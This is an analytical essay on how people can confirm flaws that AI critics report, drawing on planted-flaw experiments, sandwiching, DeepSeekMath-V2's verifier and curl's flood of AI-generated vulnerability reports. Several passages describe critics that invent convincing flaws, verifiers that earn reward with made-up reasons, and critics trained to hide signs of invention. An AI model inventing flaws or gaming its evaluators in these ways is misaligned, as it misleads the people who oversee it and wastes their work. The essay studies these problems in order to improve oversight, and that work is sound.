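The best evidence that only the time and people available limit checking comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he says it is too long for any human to check. But at ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 26 working years, so 26 people could in theory read it in one. Checking it would take longer, since a single line can stand for a lot of reasoning. Even so, the obstacle is the amount of work, because each step of the proof follows fixed rules that people can understand.

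Software removed most of that work. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, using several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. Using more than one is sensible, since a bug in Lean's core briefly let a false result through the previous summer. People have confirmed that the proof is valid without following it. If a critic claimed that some step was wrong, people could check that step the same way.

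Someone could extend this reasoning to argue that every flaw can be confirmed with enough effort, because any error of logic must appear in some small step once somebody writes the argument out in full, however long that takes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar case for model reasoning in general.

The reasoning is weaker where the flaw isn't an error of logic. Some facts can't be recovered on any budget, such as the result of an unrecorded coin flip, though this limits machines as much as people. Some judgements, like the critic's objection to the protein design, rest on learned patterns and may have no useful derivation to write out. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in an incomplete document. People could check the arithmetic if the model's calculations were written out, but they might still be unable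 to tell whether the patterns behind it are reliable.

People may also be unable to confirm a flaw because they lack a concept needed to understand the objection. The usual reply is that they could learn it, though the *abc* dispute shows that this can take even professionals a long time. Someone who believes in absolute limits might argue that a concept could be too complex for any human mind to hold and make no sense when split into parts. No one has produced a serious flaw that depends on such a concept, but people couldn't confirm an example if they had one.

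For mathematics and much of software, the evidence suggests that serious flaws are difficult rather than impossible to confirm. For long-term forecasts or judgements based on patterns, there is little evidence either way. The difference matters to developers because better tools and more specialists can help people confirm a difficult flaw, but would be wasted on one that no person could ever confirm.

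## What experiments with planted flaws measured, and what they could not

To measure how many flaws a critic helps people catch, researchers need outputs with known flaws, so they usually pay people to plant them. Two OpenAI experiments with planted flaws, one on summaries and one on computer code, supply much of the direct evidence that critiques help. But these tests can include only flaws that people recognise, so they provide little evidence about flaws that people cannot confirm.

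### Finding the flaw in a misleading summary

Saunders and colleagues asked for summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. For each question, their best model wrote one summary and a contractor wrote two, one honest and one misleading. They told the contractor to make the misleading summary clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers time to notice. For example, it might contradict something the text only implies, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The contractor also wrote a critique describing the intended flaw.

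Six other people then looked for flaws, one for each of the three kinds of summary with help and one for each without. People with help saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, starting with those it predicted people would find most helpful. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. Nobody had a time limit.

On summaries written by the model, people without critiques found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. People with critiques found one 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. The critiques therefore lowered the ratings, which a reward model would learn from. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, though people also found more of the serious ones. In an earlier trial, people found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.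 Those who saw eight took no longer than those who saw none.

People did not edit about 85% of the critiques they copied, so they may have accepted whatever the model told them. To check this, the researchers had the contractor who wrote each misleading summary look for the intended flaw among the flaws other people reported, and judge whether the rest were real.

| In misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
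|---|---|---|
| People who found the intended flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Reported flaws that the author judged real | 73% | 71% |
| Real flaws reported per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Real flaws per summary that the author had not listed | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The margins are one standard error, a measure of how much a figure would vary by chance. The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be luck. The share of real flaws barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that people with help accepted everything on the screen. However, the increase in real flaws that the author had not listed is small enough to be chance, so the evidence that critiques helped people find them is weak. These unlisted flaws are the closest thing in the experiment to natural errors with an informed judge.

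Even with critiques, people found only 45% of the intended flaws. For the rest, the critic may not have mentioned the flaw, or the person may have ignored or rejected a correct critique. Only rejected critiques bear on the ceiling, and we can't tell from that figure how many there were. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques that people saw and used, along with the intended flaws, so someone could count the rejections.

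The task was also unlikely to produce many flaws that people can't confirm, because a reader can confirm almost any real flaw in a summary of a short story by going back to the story. OpenAI acknowledged that topic-based summarisation isn't hard for people, who take only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and that its models were no more capable than people.

The researchers first tried to measure whether critiques help a person choose the better of two answers, which is closer to what RLHF needs. They treated the combined choices of five people without help as correct. By this standard, critiques written by people made individuals significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the range of chance. This standard is a problem for testing critiques because if a critique reveals a flaw that all five people missed, someone who acts on it counts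 as wrong.

### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

To measure how far a model's ability to detect flaws exceeds its ability to state them, Saunders and colleagues compared the quality of its answers under three procedures:

- $G$ (generation): the model writes one answer.
- $D$ (discrimination): the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one that it scores as less likely to be flawed.
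- $C$ (critique): the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how valid and serious the critiques are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

The *discriminator-critique gap* is $D - C$. Suppose people consider 30% of single summaries perfect, compared with 40% of those chosen by the model's scores ($D$) and 36% of those chosen using its critiques ($C$). The gap is then 4 percentage points, so the model's scores contain useful information that its critiques do not convey.

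People judged the summaries, while a program with the correct answers judged four artificial tasks. The sign of the gap depended on the task.

| Task | What a critique names | $D - C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| Making a logical formula true | A bracket that is still false | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit | Negative |
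| Sorting words alphabetically | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Negative |
| Answering questions about a passage | A wrong answer | Negative |

A negative gap may reflect lucky guesses rather than an ability to state more than the model detects. Under the critique procedure, a person or program checks each critique, so the model can guess that a digit is wrong and get credit if it is. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this.

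The gap for summaries stayed roughly the same across models of different sizes. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise, but they were also better at recognising flawed answers. On most of the artificial tasks the gap may have shrunk with size, while on the passage questions it grew. Overall, the researchers found no clear sign that larger models would close the gap.

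Some of the positive gap for summaries may come from cues about who wrote them rather than from unstated flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a particular contractor's writing style and correctly predict a flaw because that contractor's summaries often have flaws, without identifying what is wrong with the summary.

A more basic limitation for studying the ceiling is that the model learned to recognise flawed summaries from human labels, and people also judged the quality of the summaries it chose. A flaw that people can't recognise even when told about it doesn't count against an answer in either case. The gap can therefore suggest how far $K$, the set of flaws the critic can state, falls short of what the model detects, but not how many flaws lie outside $V$, the set people can confirm.

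McAleese and colleagues later found that a discriminator can miss bugs that critics catch, so its accuracy is an imperfect measure of the flaws a model can detect. The researchers trained models to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Even a gap of zero between discriminator and critic would not prove that the critic had stated every flaw it could detect, since the discriminator may have missed some of them too.

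Saunders and colleagues tried a two-step debate in which the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. It wrote several critiques of each summary, predicted how helpful a person would find them, and used the highest prediction as its measure of how flawed the summary was. Writing more critiques made its choices more accurate, but accuracy levelled off below what the model achieved by judging directly whether a summary was flawed. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness predictions favoured nitpicks over serious flaws. No person judged the critiques, so the result is weak evidence about how well people would do in the same debate.

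### The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They also had to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code.

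Known bugs made obscure critiques easier to validate. Without them, contractors may also overlook what a critique leaves out, or prefer one critique to another for its style. Many unaltered answers contain no serious bug, so they are of little use for training a critic. Contractors agreed with one another more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about other qualities, such as comprehensiveness.

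The researchers also tested natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's work. These were usually less serious and easier to catch than the inserted bugs.

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attributed their lower performance mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT's detection of inserted bugs.

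CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people working alone. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims, and the researchers did not know what balance would be best for training. Invented bugs can lead evaluators into mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

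The contractors who judged whether a critique had caught a bug could see a description of that bug. Evaluators without the description might have rejected some critiques that the contractors accepted, so CriticGPT's detection rate does not measure how often people would confirm its findings unaided.

### Flaws in answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of answers rated flawless.

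The figures cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of the flawless answers, people would have downgraded 24% of that quarter, or 6% of all the flawless answers, the same proportion as without critiques. If it reported problems in half of them, people would have downgraded 12%. Either way, CriticGPT would help a developer choose which answers to review again, but the comparison doesn't show that it makes people four times better at finding flaws.

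This is still the study's best evidence about errors that nobody had planted or noticed beforehand. But there was no answer key, so contractors may have accepted some persuasive but mistaken critiques and rejected some correct ones because they couldn't confirm them.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on data without inserted bugs. These critics did much worse at catching both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people judged the results. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to, which gave the reward model worse training data. If so, a good critic may be hard to train in fields where nobody can supply known flaws.

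However, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If contractors insert only bugs they understand well, a critic trained on those bugs may learn to look for little else. Planting flaws can therefore limit $K$ as well as what the test measures.

### Expert-labelled errors and a newer study with people

*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, covers harder subjects, including medicine, graduate-level science, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Some of the errors are natural mistakes that GPT-4 made on medical exam questions, and others were planted. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts, most with PhDs, revised many of the drafts so that they could fool a non-expert with internet access.

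Recchia and colleagues tested models as critics, but nobody used the critiques. A model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, identify the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as several other models but was worse at explaining what was wrong with them. In a 2026 version of the paper, the best models identified the error in 69% of flawed science solutions and 80% of flawed medical ones.

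A single clinician identified the medical errors only 34% of the time. Clinicians might have been able to confirm the other errors, because this one had to look for errors rather than check a description of one. The score also depends on whether two descriptions match, which can be ambiguous. On the science questions, the AI model o3's answer about the first error matched the experts' only 79% of the time, even though it was given the correct solution alongside the flawed one.

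Researchers have to test people as well as critics to learn how much critiques help, and newer results with people are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of simple oversight methods, which gave no overall advantage. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Giving evaluators a search engine may therefore make them more confident without helping them confirm more flaws.

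### Why a test set contains only flaws that people can recognise

A contractor who labels a natural error has already confirmed it, so it belongs to $V$ for at least that person. A contractor who plants a flaw also knows what is wrong and can explain it. The test sets described so far therefore contain only flaws that at least one person can confirm, and they cannot be used to measure how often a policy produces flaws that nobody can confirm.

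Quality checks make the selection stricter. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of their 319 medical exam questions because neither of two clinicians had reached the official answer. In their surgery data, both reviewers objected to 598 of 2,383 sentences, and only one objected to another 479, which the researchers left out of the evaluation. Leaving them out was sensible, since a benchmark needs correct answers. But real flaws that a specialist finds hard to recognise would tend to be among them, along with plenty of mistaken objections. Showing each reviewer the other's objection would help to separate the real flaws from the mistaken objections, because a reviewer who had overlooked a flaw could then confirm it.

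The effect on a headline result can be large. Suppose researchers plant 1,000 bugs, and evaluators with a critic's help catch 850 of them, or 85%. A developer wants to know what share of the policy's real bugs these evaluators would catch. Let $u$ be the share of real bugs that they could not confirm even if the critic stated them. If they catch confirmable real bugs as often as planted ones, and never act on a bug they can't confirm, the share they catch overall is

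$$0.85 \times (1 - u).$$

The evaluators catch 85% of real bugs if they can confirm all of them ($u$ = 0), but 59.5% if 30% are unconfirmable ($u$ = 30%). In the second case, out of 200 real bugs, 60 would be unconfirmable and the evaluators would catch 119 of the other 140.

All 1,000 planted bugs are confirmable, so the experiment would give the same result in both cases. Someone who thought beforehand that 30% was as likely as zero should still think so afterwards. Planting 100,000 bugs would make the 85% figure more precise but provide no information about $u$.

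The experiment is more useful for comparing methods. Applying the same 30% to the results of Saunders and colleagues lowers the share of flaws that people find from 27% to 19% without critiques and from 45% to 32% with them. Critiques still raise the number of flaws found by about two-thirds. Planted flaws can therefore give good evidence that a critic helps, even if they leave a developer unsure how many flaws remain.

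The selection argument is weaker for planted flaws than for labelled ones. The person who plants a flaw doesn't have to discover it, so it can be one that other people would struggle to confirm. In Leike's example of a backdoor hidden in a source of randomness, the attacker could give researchers a record of what the code does, and they could then measure how often experts reject a correct critique of the backdoor. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs, which might produce flaws stranger than any a contractor would think of. Researchers would still need a trustworthy reason to believe that the original was sound and the altered version was not.

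### Using software tests as the answer key

A program can fail a test even if nobody knows why. McAleese and colleagues relied on this fact in an experiment with difficult programming competition problems. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. They were given critiques of both solutions but could not run the code.

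The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many solutions to get pairs that people found hard to tell apart, but they used much less computing power on the critiques. The critics could not spot the bugs, so the result does not show whether contractors could have confirmed them.

With a stronger critic, the same design could measure the ceiling for contractors under these conditions. An expert could mark which critiques correctly explained the failure, and the researchers could count how often contractors rejected the correct ones. But the method works only where tests can show whether an answer is correct. In those fields, developers can train a policy directly on the test results and have less need for people to judge critiques.

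### Sandwiching: experts who hold the answers

Another way to study flaws that evaluators can't confirm is to choose evaluators who know less than the people who wrote the answer key. Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach like this in 2021, and researchers call it *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the evaluators' and the experts'. The evaluators judge the model's work with AI assistance, and researchers check their judgments against the experts' answers. Saunders and colleagues note that researchers can create this gap in ability by recruiting evaluators without expertise or by giving evaluators less time.

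Recchia and colleagues describe an early test by Samuel Bowman and others in 2022. People could talk to a language model while answering exam questions from many fields or questions about stories they could not read in full. They did better than the model alone or people without it. They had ordinary conversations with the model rather than receiving critiques, and the test measured whether they chose the right answer, not whether they identified a flaw.

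Such results may not carry over to stronger models. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes data from earlier, more optimistic work on simple oversight methods. People in that work knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

Sandwiching can test flaws that lie outside $V$ for a novice but inside it for an expert. Suppose a surgeon has confirmed an error in a treatment plan, and a critic explains it to people with no medical training. If most of them can't confirm the error, the ceiling for such evaluators is low. If most can, the critic has raised their ceiling by pointing to a flaw that the surgeon had already confirmed was real.

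Success with novices is weaker evidence about experts who supervise superhuman work. A critic explaining surgery to a novice can draw on textbooks and on explanations that have already worked for beginners. It would have no such material for a flaw that depends on a concept no human has yet learned. How researchers handicap the evaluators also matters. An expert given five minutes may need only another hour to confirm a flaw, so an experiment with hurried experts can stand in for checks that take too long, but not for checks that require a concept the expert lacks.

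Sandwiching also depends on the experts being right. If they all miss a flaw, the answer key lists the flawed work as correct, and a critic that reports the flaw appears to be inventing it.

### FrontierMath and errors that people find late

Experts' answer keys can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review.

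The revised version followed in June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 350 problems in the original benchmark, so the changes affected 42% of them. They affected 19 of the 50 research-level problems, or 38%.

Unlike planted flaws, these errors occurred naturally, and they had survived in a benchmark that people used to measure advanced AI systems. At least some were outside $U$, the flaws that the original checkers found unaided, but inside $V$ for the later reviewers. The episode is good evidence that AI assistance can help people find natural errors in expert work. But it was not a controlled experiment, so we don't know how many of the errors another careful review without AI would have found.

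The correction is much less informative about errors that people can't confirm. Reviewers could correct a problem only after deciding that something was wrong with it. If the AI-assisted review flagged a real error that they could not understand, they may have dismissed it as a false alarm. Epoch AI's changelog counts corrections and removals, not rejected flags. With a record of the rejected flags, someone could re-examine them several years later using better tools. Any that proved correct would be flaws that a critic had pointed out but the first reviewers had failed to confirm.

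Researchers can sometimes compare two independent reviews to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one review finds 40 errors and another finds 30, with 20 appearing in both. The second review caught half of the errors that the first one found. If it also caught half of all the errors, there are about 60 in total, of which the two reviews have found 50. This calculation assumes that every error has a similar chance of appearing in either review. Errors that neither group of reviewers can confirm will appear in neither review, so the estimate of ten remaining errors does not include them.

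## Telling real flaws from invented ones

If an evaluator cannot confirm a flaw that a critic reports, the flaw may be real or invented. Critics do invent flaws, usually by mistake, and McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT did so more often than human reviewers. Saunders and colleagues note, as a limitation of their work, that misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones. Where that is true, reading a critique more carefully won't help an evaluator tell which kind it is.

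### When real and invented critiques look the same

Let $E$ be everything an evaluator can learn from a critique in the time available, including its wording, the steps they can follow and the results of any tests they run. Suppose they accept a critique with probability $a(E)$. They then accept real critiques at the rate

$$\sum_E a(E)\,P(E \mid \text{real})$$

and invented ones at the rate

$$\sum_E a(E)\,P(E \mid \text{invented}).$$

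If real and invented critiques produce each $E$ equally often, the two sums are equal whatever rule the evaluator uses. A lenient evaluator might accept 80% of both kinds and a strict one 10%, but neither can accept real critiques more often than invented ones.

Suppose a critic claims that Leike's hypothetical drug will damage the liver after thirty years by slowly altering a protein. The evaluator can check that the protein exists, that the drug binds to it, and that patients are healthy so far, but all three could be true whether or not the harm is real.

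Real and invented critiques are rarely exactly alike. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all kinds of evidence, between the chance that a real critique produces that evidence and the chance that an invented one does. An evaluator's acceptance rates for real and invented critiques can differ by at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, an evaluator who accepts 60% of invented critiques can accept at most 65% of real ones. For the path check, $\delta$ is close to 1, because trying `/safedir_private` gives one result if the flaw is real and another if it isn't.

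### What the critic's reliability adds

An evaluator who learns nothing from a critique's content can still learn something from the fact that the critic objected. Suppose 20 out of 100 outputs have a deep flaw, meaning one that the evaluator cannot confirm. One critic objects to 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Another objects to 90% of each. The table shows the results for both critics.

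| | Objects to 90% of flawed and 10% of sound outputs | Objects to 90% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs that draw an objection | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound outputs that draw an objection | 8 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Chance of a flaw after an objection | 69% | 20% |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | 3% | 20% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of outputs is flawed, and the critic objects to a share $t$ of flawed outputs and $f$ of sound ones, then

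$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Even if the two critics wrote identical critiques of the same output, the evaluator should take one seriously and ignore the other, because the evaluator is learning from the critic's reliability rather than its argument. The 69% is the chance that the output has *some* deep flaw, which may not be the one the critic named, so it may be enough to justify rejecting the output but not enough to repair it.

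Saunders and colleagues made their critic write a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, so the existence of a critique was no evidence of a flaw. They relied instead on separate scores for how likely the answer was to be flawed and how likely the critique was to be helpful.

To use the formula, the evaluator needs $t$, $f$ and $\pi$. They can measure $t$ and $f$ only on outputs whose flaws somebody has already established, and experiments with planted flaws cannot measure $\pi$ for flaws that nobody can confirm. If only one output in 100 has a deep flaw, an objection from the better critic raises the chance of one to just 8%. Counting objections helps a little, since the better critic objects to 26% of outputs and the other to 90%, but a critic that picked 26% of outputs at random would produce the same count.

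### Rewards for convincing critiques and for silence

The critic described earlier earns 1 point for an accepted critique and loses $c$ points for a rejected one. If evaluators accept real and invented deep flaws equally often, both kinds earn the same on average, so no value of $c$ can encourage one and discourage the other. Inventing a plausible flaw is also likely to be easier than finding a real one, so training on acceptance favours whatever convinces evaluators.

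Developers could reward the critic for staying silent. If evaluators accept 60% of objections and $c = 1$, an objection earns 0.2 points on average, so a reward of 0.3 for silence would stop the critic from inventing deep flaws, but also from reporting real ones.

Penalizing critiques for being wrong, rather than for being rejected, would separate real flaws from invented ones, but somebody has to find out which critiques are wrong. Suppose an accepted critique earns one point, a rejected one loses none, and a developer thoroughly investigates 2% of all critiques. An invented flaw that evaluators accept 60% of the time then loses points on average once the penalty exceeds 30 points. This could work for flaws that take a specialist a month to confirm, since the specialist would see only a small sample, but not for flaws that no specialist can confirm.

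Saunders and colleagues want a critic that can explain the flaws it detects but cannot write convincing critiques of sound answers. Rewarding the critic when people accept its critiques works against the second aim, because it trains the critic to be convincing whether or not a flaw exists.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: right score, invented reasons

A critic can be right that an output is flawed and still invent the reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a *verifier*, a model that the company DeepSeek trained to check mathematical proofs. The verifier reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, summarises any issues it finds, and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a broadly sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or critical gap.

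The researchers gathered 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with another model, and had mathematicians score a sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's reward was

$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided it followed the required format. This reward depends on the score but not on the issues. Suppose a proof fails because step 7 divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 and complains about step 3, which is fine, receives the full reward. It might have guessed the score from the difficulty of the problem or the style of the proof.

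Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as well. An analysis got 0 if all the flaws it named were invalid and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 only if it named no invalid flaws and its wording and score were also right. The researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score backed only by invented issues earned nothing.

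On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. But those grades came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from issues that only the meta-verifier would rate as valid. New grades from mathematicians would be better evidence. Mathematicians did judge that the whole system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is some independent evidence that it works.

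The meta-verifier does not discourage a verifier from missing flaws, because it is instructed to treat an analysis that reports none as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The mathematicians' scores make up for this, because a verifier gets no reward for giving 1 to a proof they scored 0. Training could therefore discourage both missed and invented flaws, but only because people knew which proofs were wrong and could judge each reported issue, which is impossible for flaws that nobody can confirm.

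Later in the project, the researchers automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports issues, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported issue survives, the proof receives a perfect score. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

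In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if the meta-verifier consistently rejects a certain kind of real flaw, a proof with only that kind of flaw gets a perfect score. The verifier then loses reward for reporting the flaw, so the training data includes the meta-verifier's ceiling.

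### How invented vulnerabilities burdened curl

Even when people can check whether a flaw is real, invented flaws are a problem if checking takes much longer than inventing. This happened to curl, a free tool and software library for transferring data over networks. From 2019 the project paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. According to LWN, a minor one earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000.

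Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. His slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show a junk report that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened and included a made-up record of a debugging session.

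Each submission took three or four people between thirty minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. One submission in 20 was a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. At the earlier rate of about 15%, with the same effort per submission, it would have spent 10 to 80 hours. Some team members might have only three hours a week for curl.

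The project tried several remedies. LWN reports that Stenberg added a form asking people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four submissions. Banning users or lowering their reputation scores was ineffective because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. Others suggested an entry fee, perhaps refunded for valid reports, which would have worked like the penalty $c$. Stenberg decided against it, partly because it would deter some people with real findings.

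Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". Stenberg wrote in a post that appears alongside *The pressure* on his blog that submissions then fell substantially. He could not be sure why, because curl had also moved to a different reporting platform. It returned to the old platform in March, still without payments.

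In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been practically gone since the spring. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools had also improved, and the two effects are hard to separate. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, from April, says the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and another 30% of reports were ordinary bugs.

But the work did not shrink. Stenberg says in his slides that an issue takes hours to days to process, and that better reports take longer. About ten reports arrived each day during one stretch in October, according to his newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project then decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them.

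Current reports are more often wrong about how much a problem matters than about whether it exists. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed a few more vulnerabilities a year earlier. The reports came with *reproducers*, programs or instructions that trigger the reported behaviour. A reproducer can show that code misbehaves, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could exploit it.

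A report's confidence is little help in judging whether a flaw is real. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but curl's team upheld only one. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

Stenberg's slides also include an estimate from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at thirty minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Unlike curl's maintainers, a developer who trains a policy on critiques can at least choose how many to generate.

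### Whether invented flaws give themselves away

One reply to the indistinguishability argument is that invented flaws usually show signs of being invented. The critic may contradict itself, stay vague, or make predictions that fail. There is good reason to expect this, because a real flaw is connected to many other facts, and a false story has to fit all the ones an evaluator might check. For example, looking for the nonexistent function was enough to disprove the report about it.

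Inconsistency is easy to test for. An evaluator can ask the critic about the same output many times, without letting it see its earlier replies, and compare the flaws it names. This exposes a critic that makes up a different flaw each time. But a critic with a stable misconception will repeat the same false claim, and copies of one model are likely to share their misconceptions. A critic could also learn to invent flaws in a predictable way, for instance by always blaming the longest step in a proof.

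Vagueness is a weaker sign of an invented flaw. Stenberg's slides describe early AI reports as confident in tone with "zero substance", yet the invented debugging session included details as specific as the contents of the processor's registers. Generating detail with a language model takes almost no effort. In *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, Stenberg mentions a 736-line report that was much longer than necessary. A critique of a real flaw may also be vague if the critic detects the flaw but struggles to describe it, so evaluators who reject every vague critique will miss some real flaws.

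Failed predictions are the best of the three signs. Suppose a critic says a footbridge will sway dangerously and predicts how a scale model will move in a wind tunnel. If such a prediction would come true 90% of the time for a real flaw and 10% of the time for an invented one, a correct prediction raises the chance that the flaw is real from 20% to 69%. The reliable critic's objection had the same effect, but here the evaluator doesn't need to know the critic's record. A layperson can watch the model sway without understanding the aerodynamics, so a good prediction can bring a flaw within $V$ for someone who can't follow the argument.

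This stops working when a flaw has no consequences that anyone can observe in time, as with the slow-acting drug or a backdoor that opens only for a secret input the critic does not know. It also stops working if the critic picks predictions that would come true even without the flaw. A critic might predict that some patients taking the drug will report headaches, which is true of many safe drugs. The evaluator has to know how often safe drugs cause headaches to see that this proves little, and in an unfamiliar field they may not know.

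Training can also remove any sign that evaluators use to spot invented flaws. Suppose evaluators receive 100 real and 100 invented critiques, and 10% of the real ones and 40% of the invented ones are vague. If they reject all the vague ones, they accept 90 real and 60 invented critiques, so 60% of those they accept are real. But a critic rewarded for acceptance will learn to add detail. Once only 10% of its invented critiques are vague, evaluators accept 90 of each, and the share of real ones falls back to 50%.

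Developers can slow this down by keeping some tests out of the reward. For example, they could check a critic's consistency only after training. The test then stays informative for longer, unless developers retrain the critic each time it fails, because repeated retraining would select for critics that pass.

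## Whether an explanation can teach the evaluator enough

Invented flaws would matter less if evaluators could learn to check claims they cannot check today. An *explanatory critique* names a flaw and also teaches what the evaluator needs to confirm it. A layperson who hears the objection about the swaying footbridge might study how wind acts on a deck, practise on several older bridges, and then judge the objection themselves. The lesson turns evaluator $e$ into a better-informed evaluator $e'$, so a flaw outside $V(e, t)$ may lie inside $V(e', t)$.

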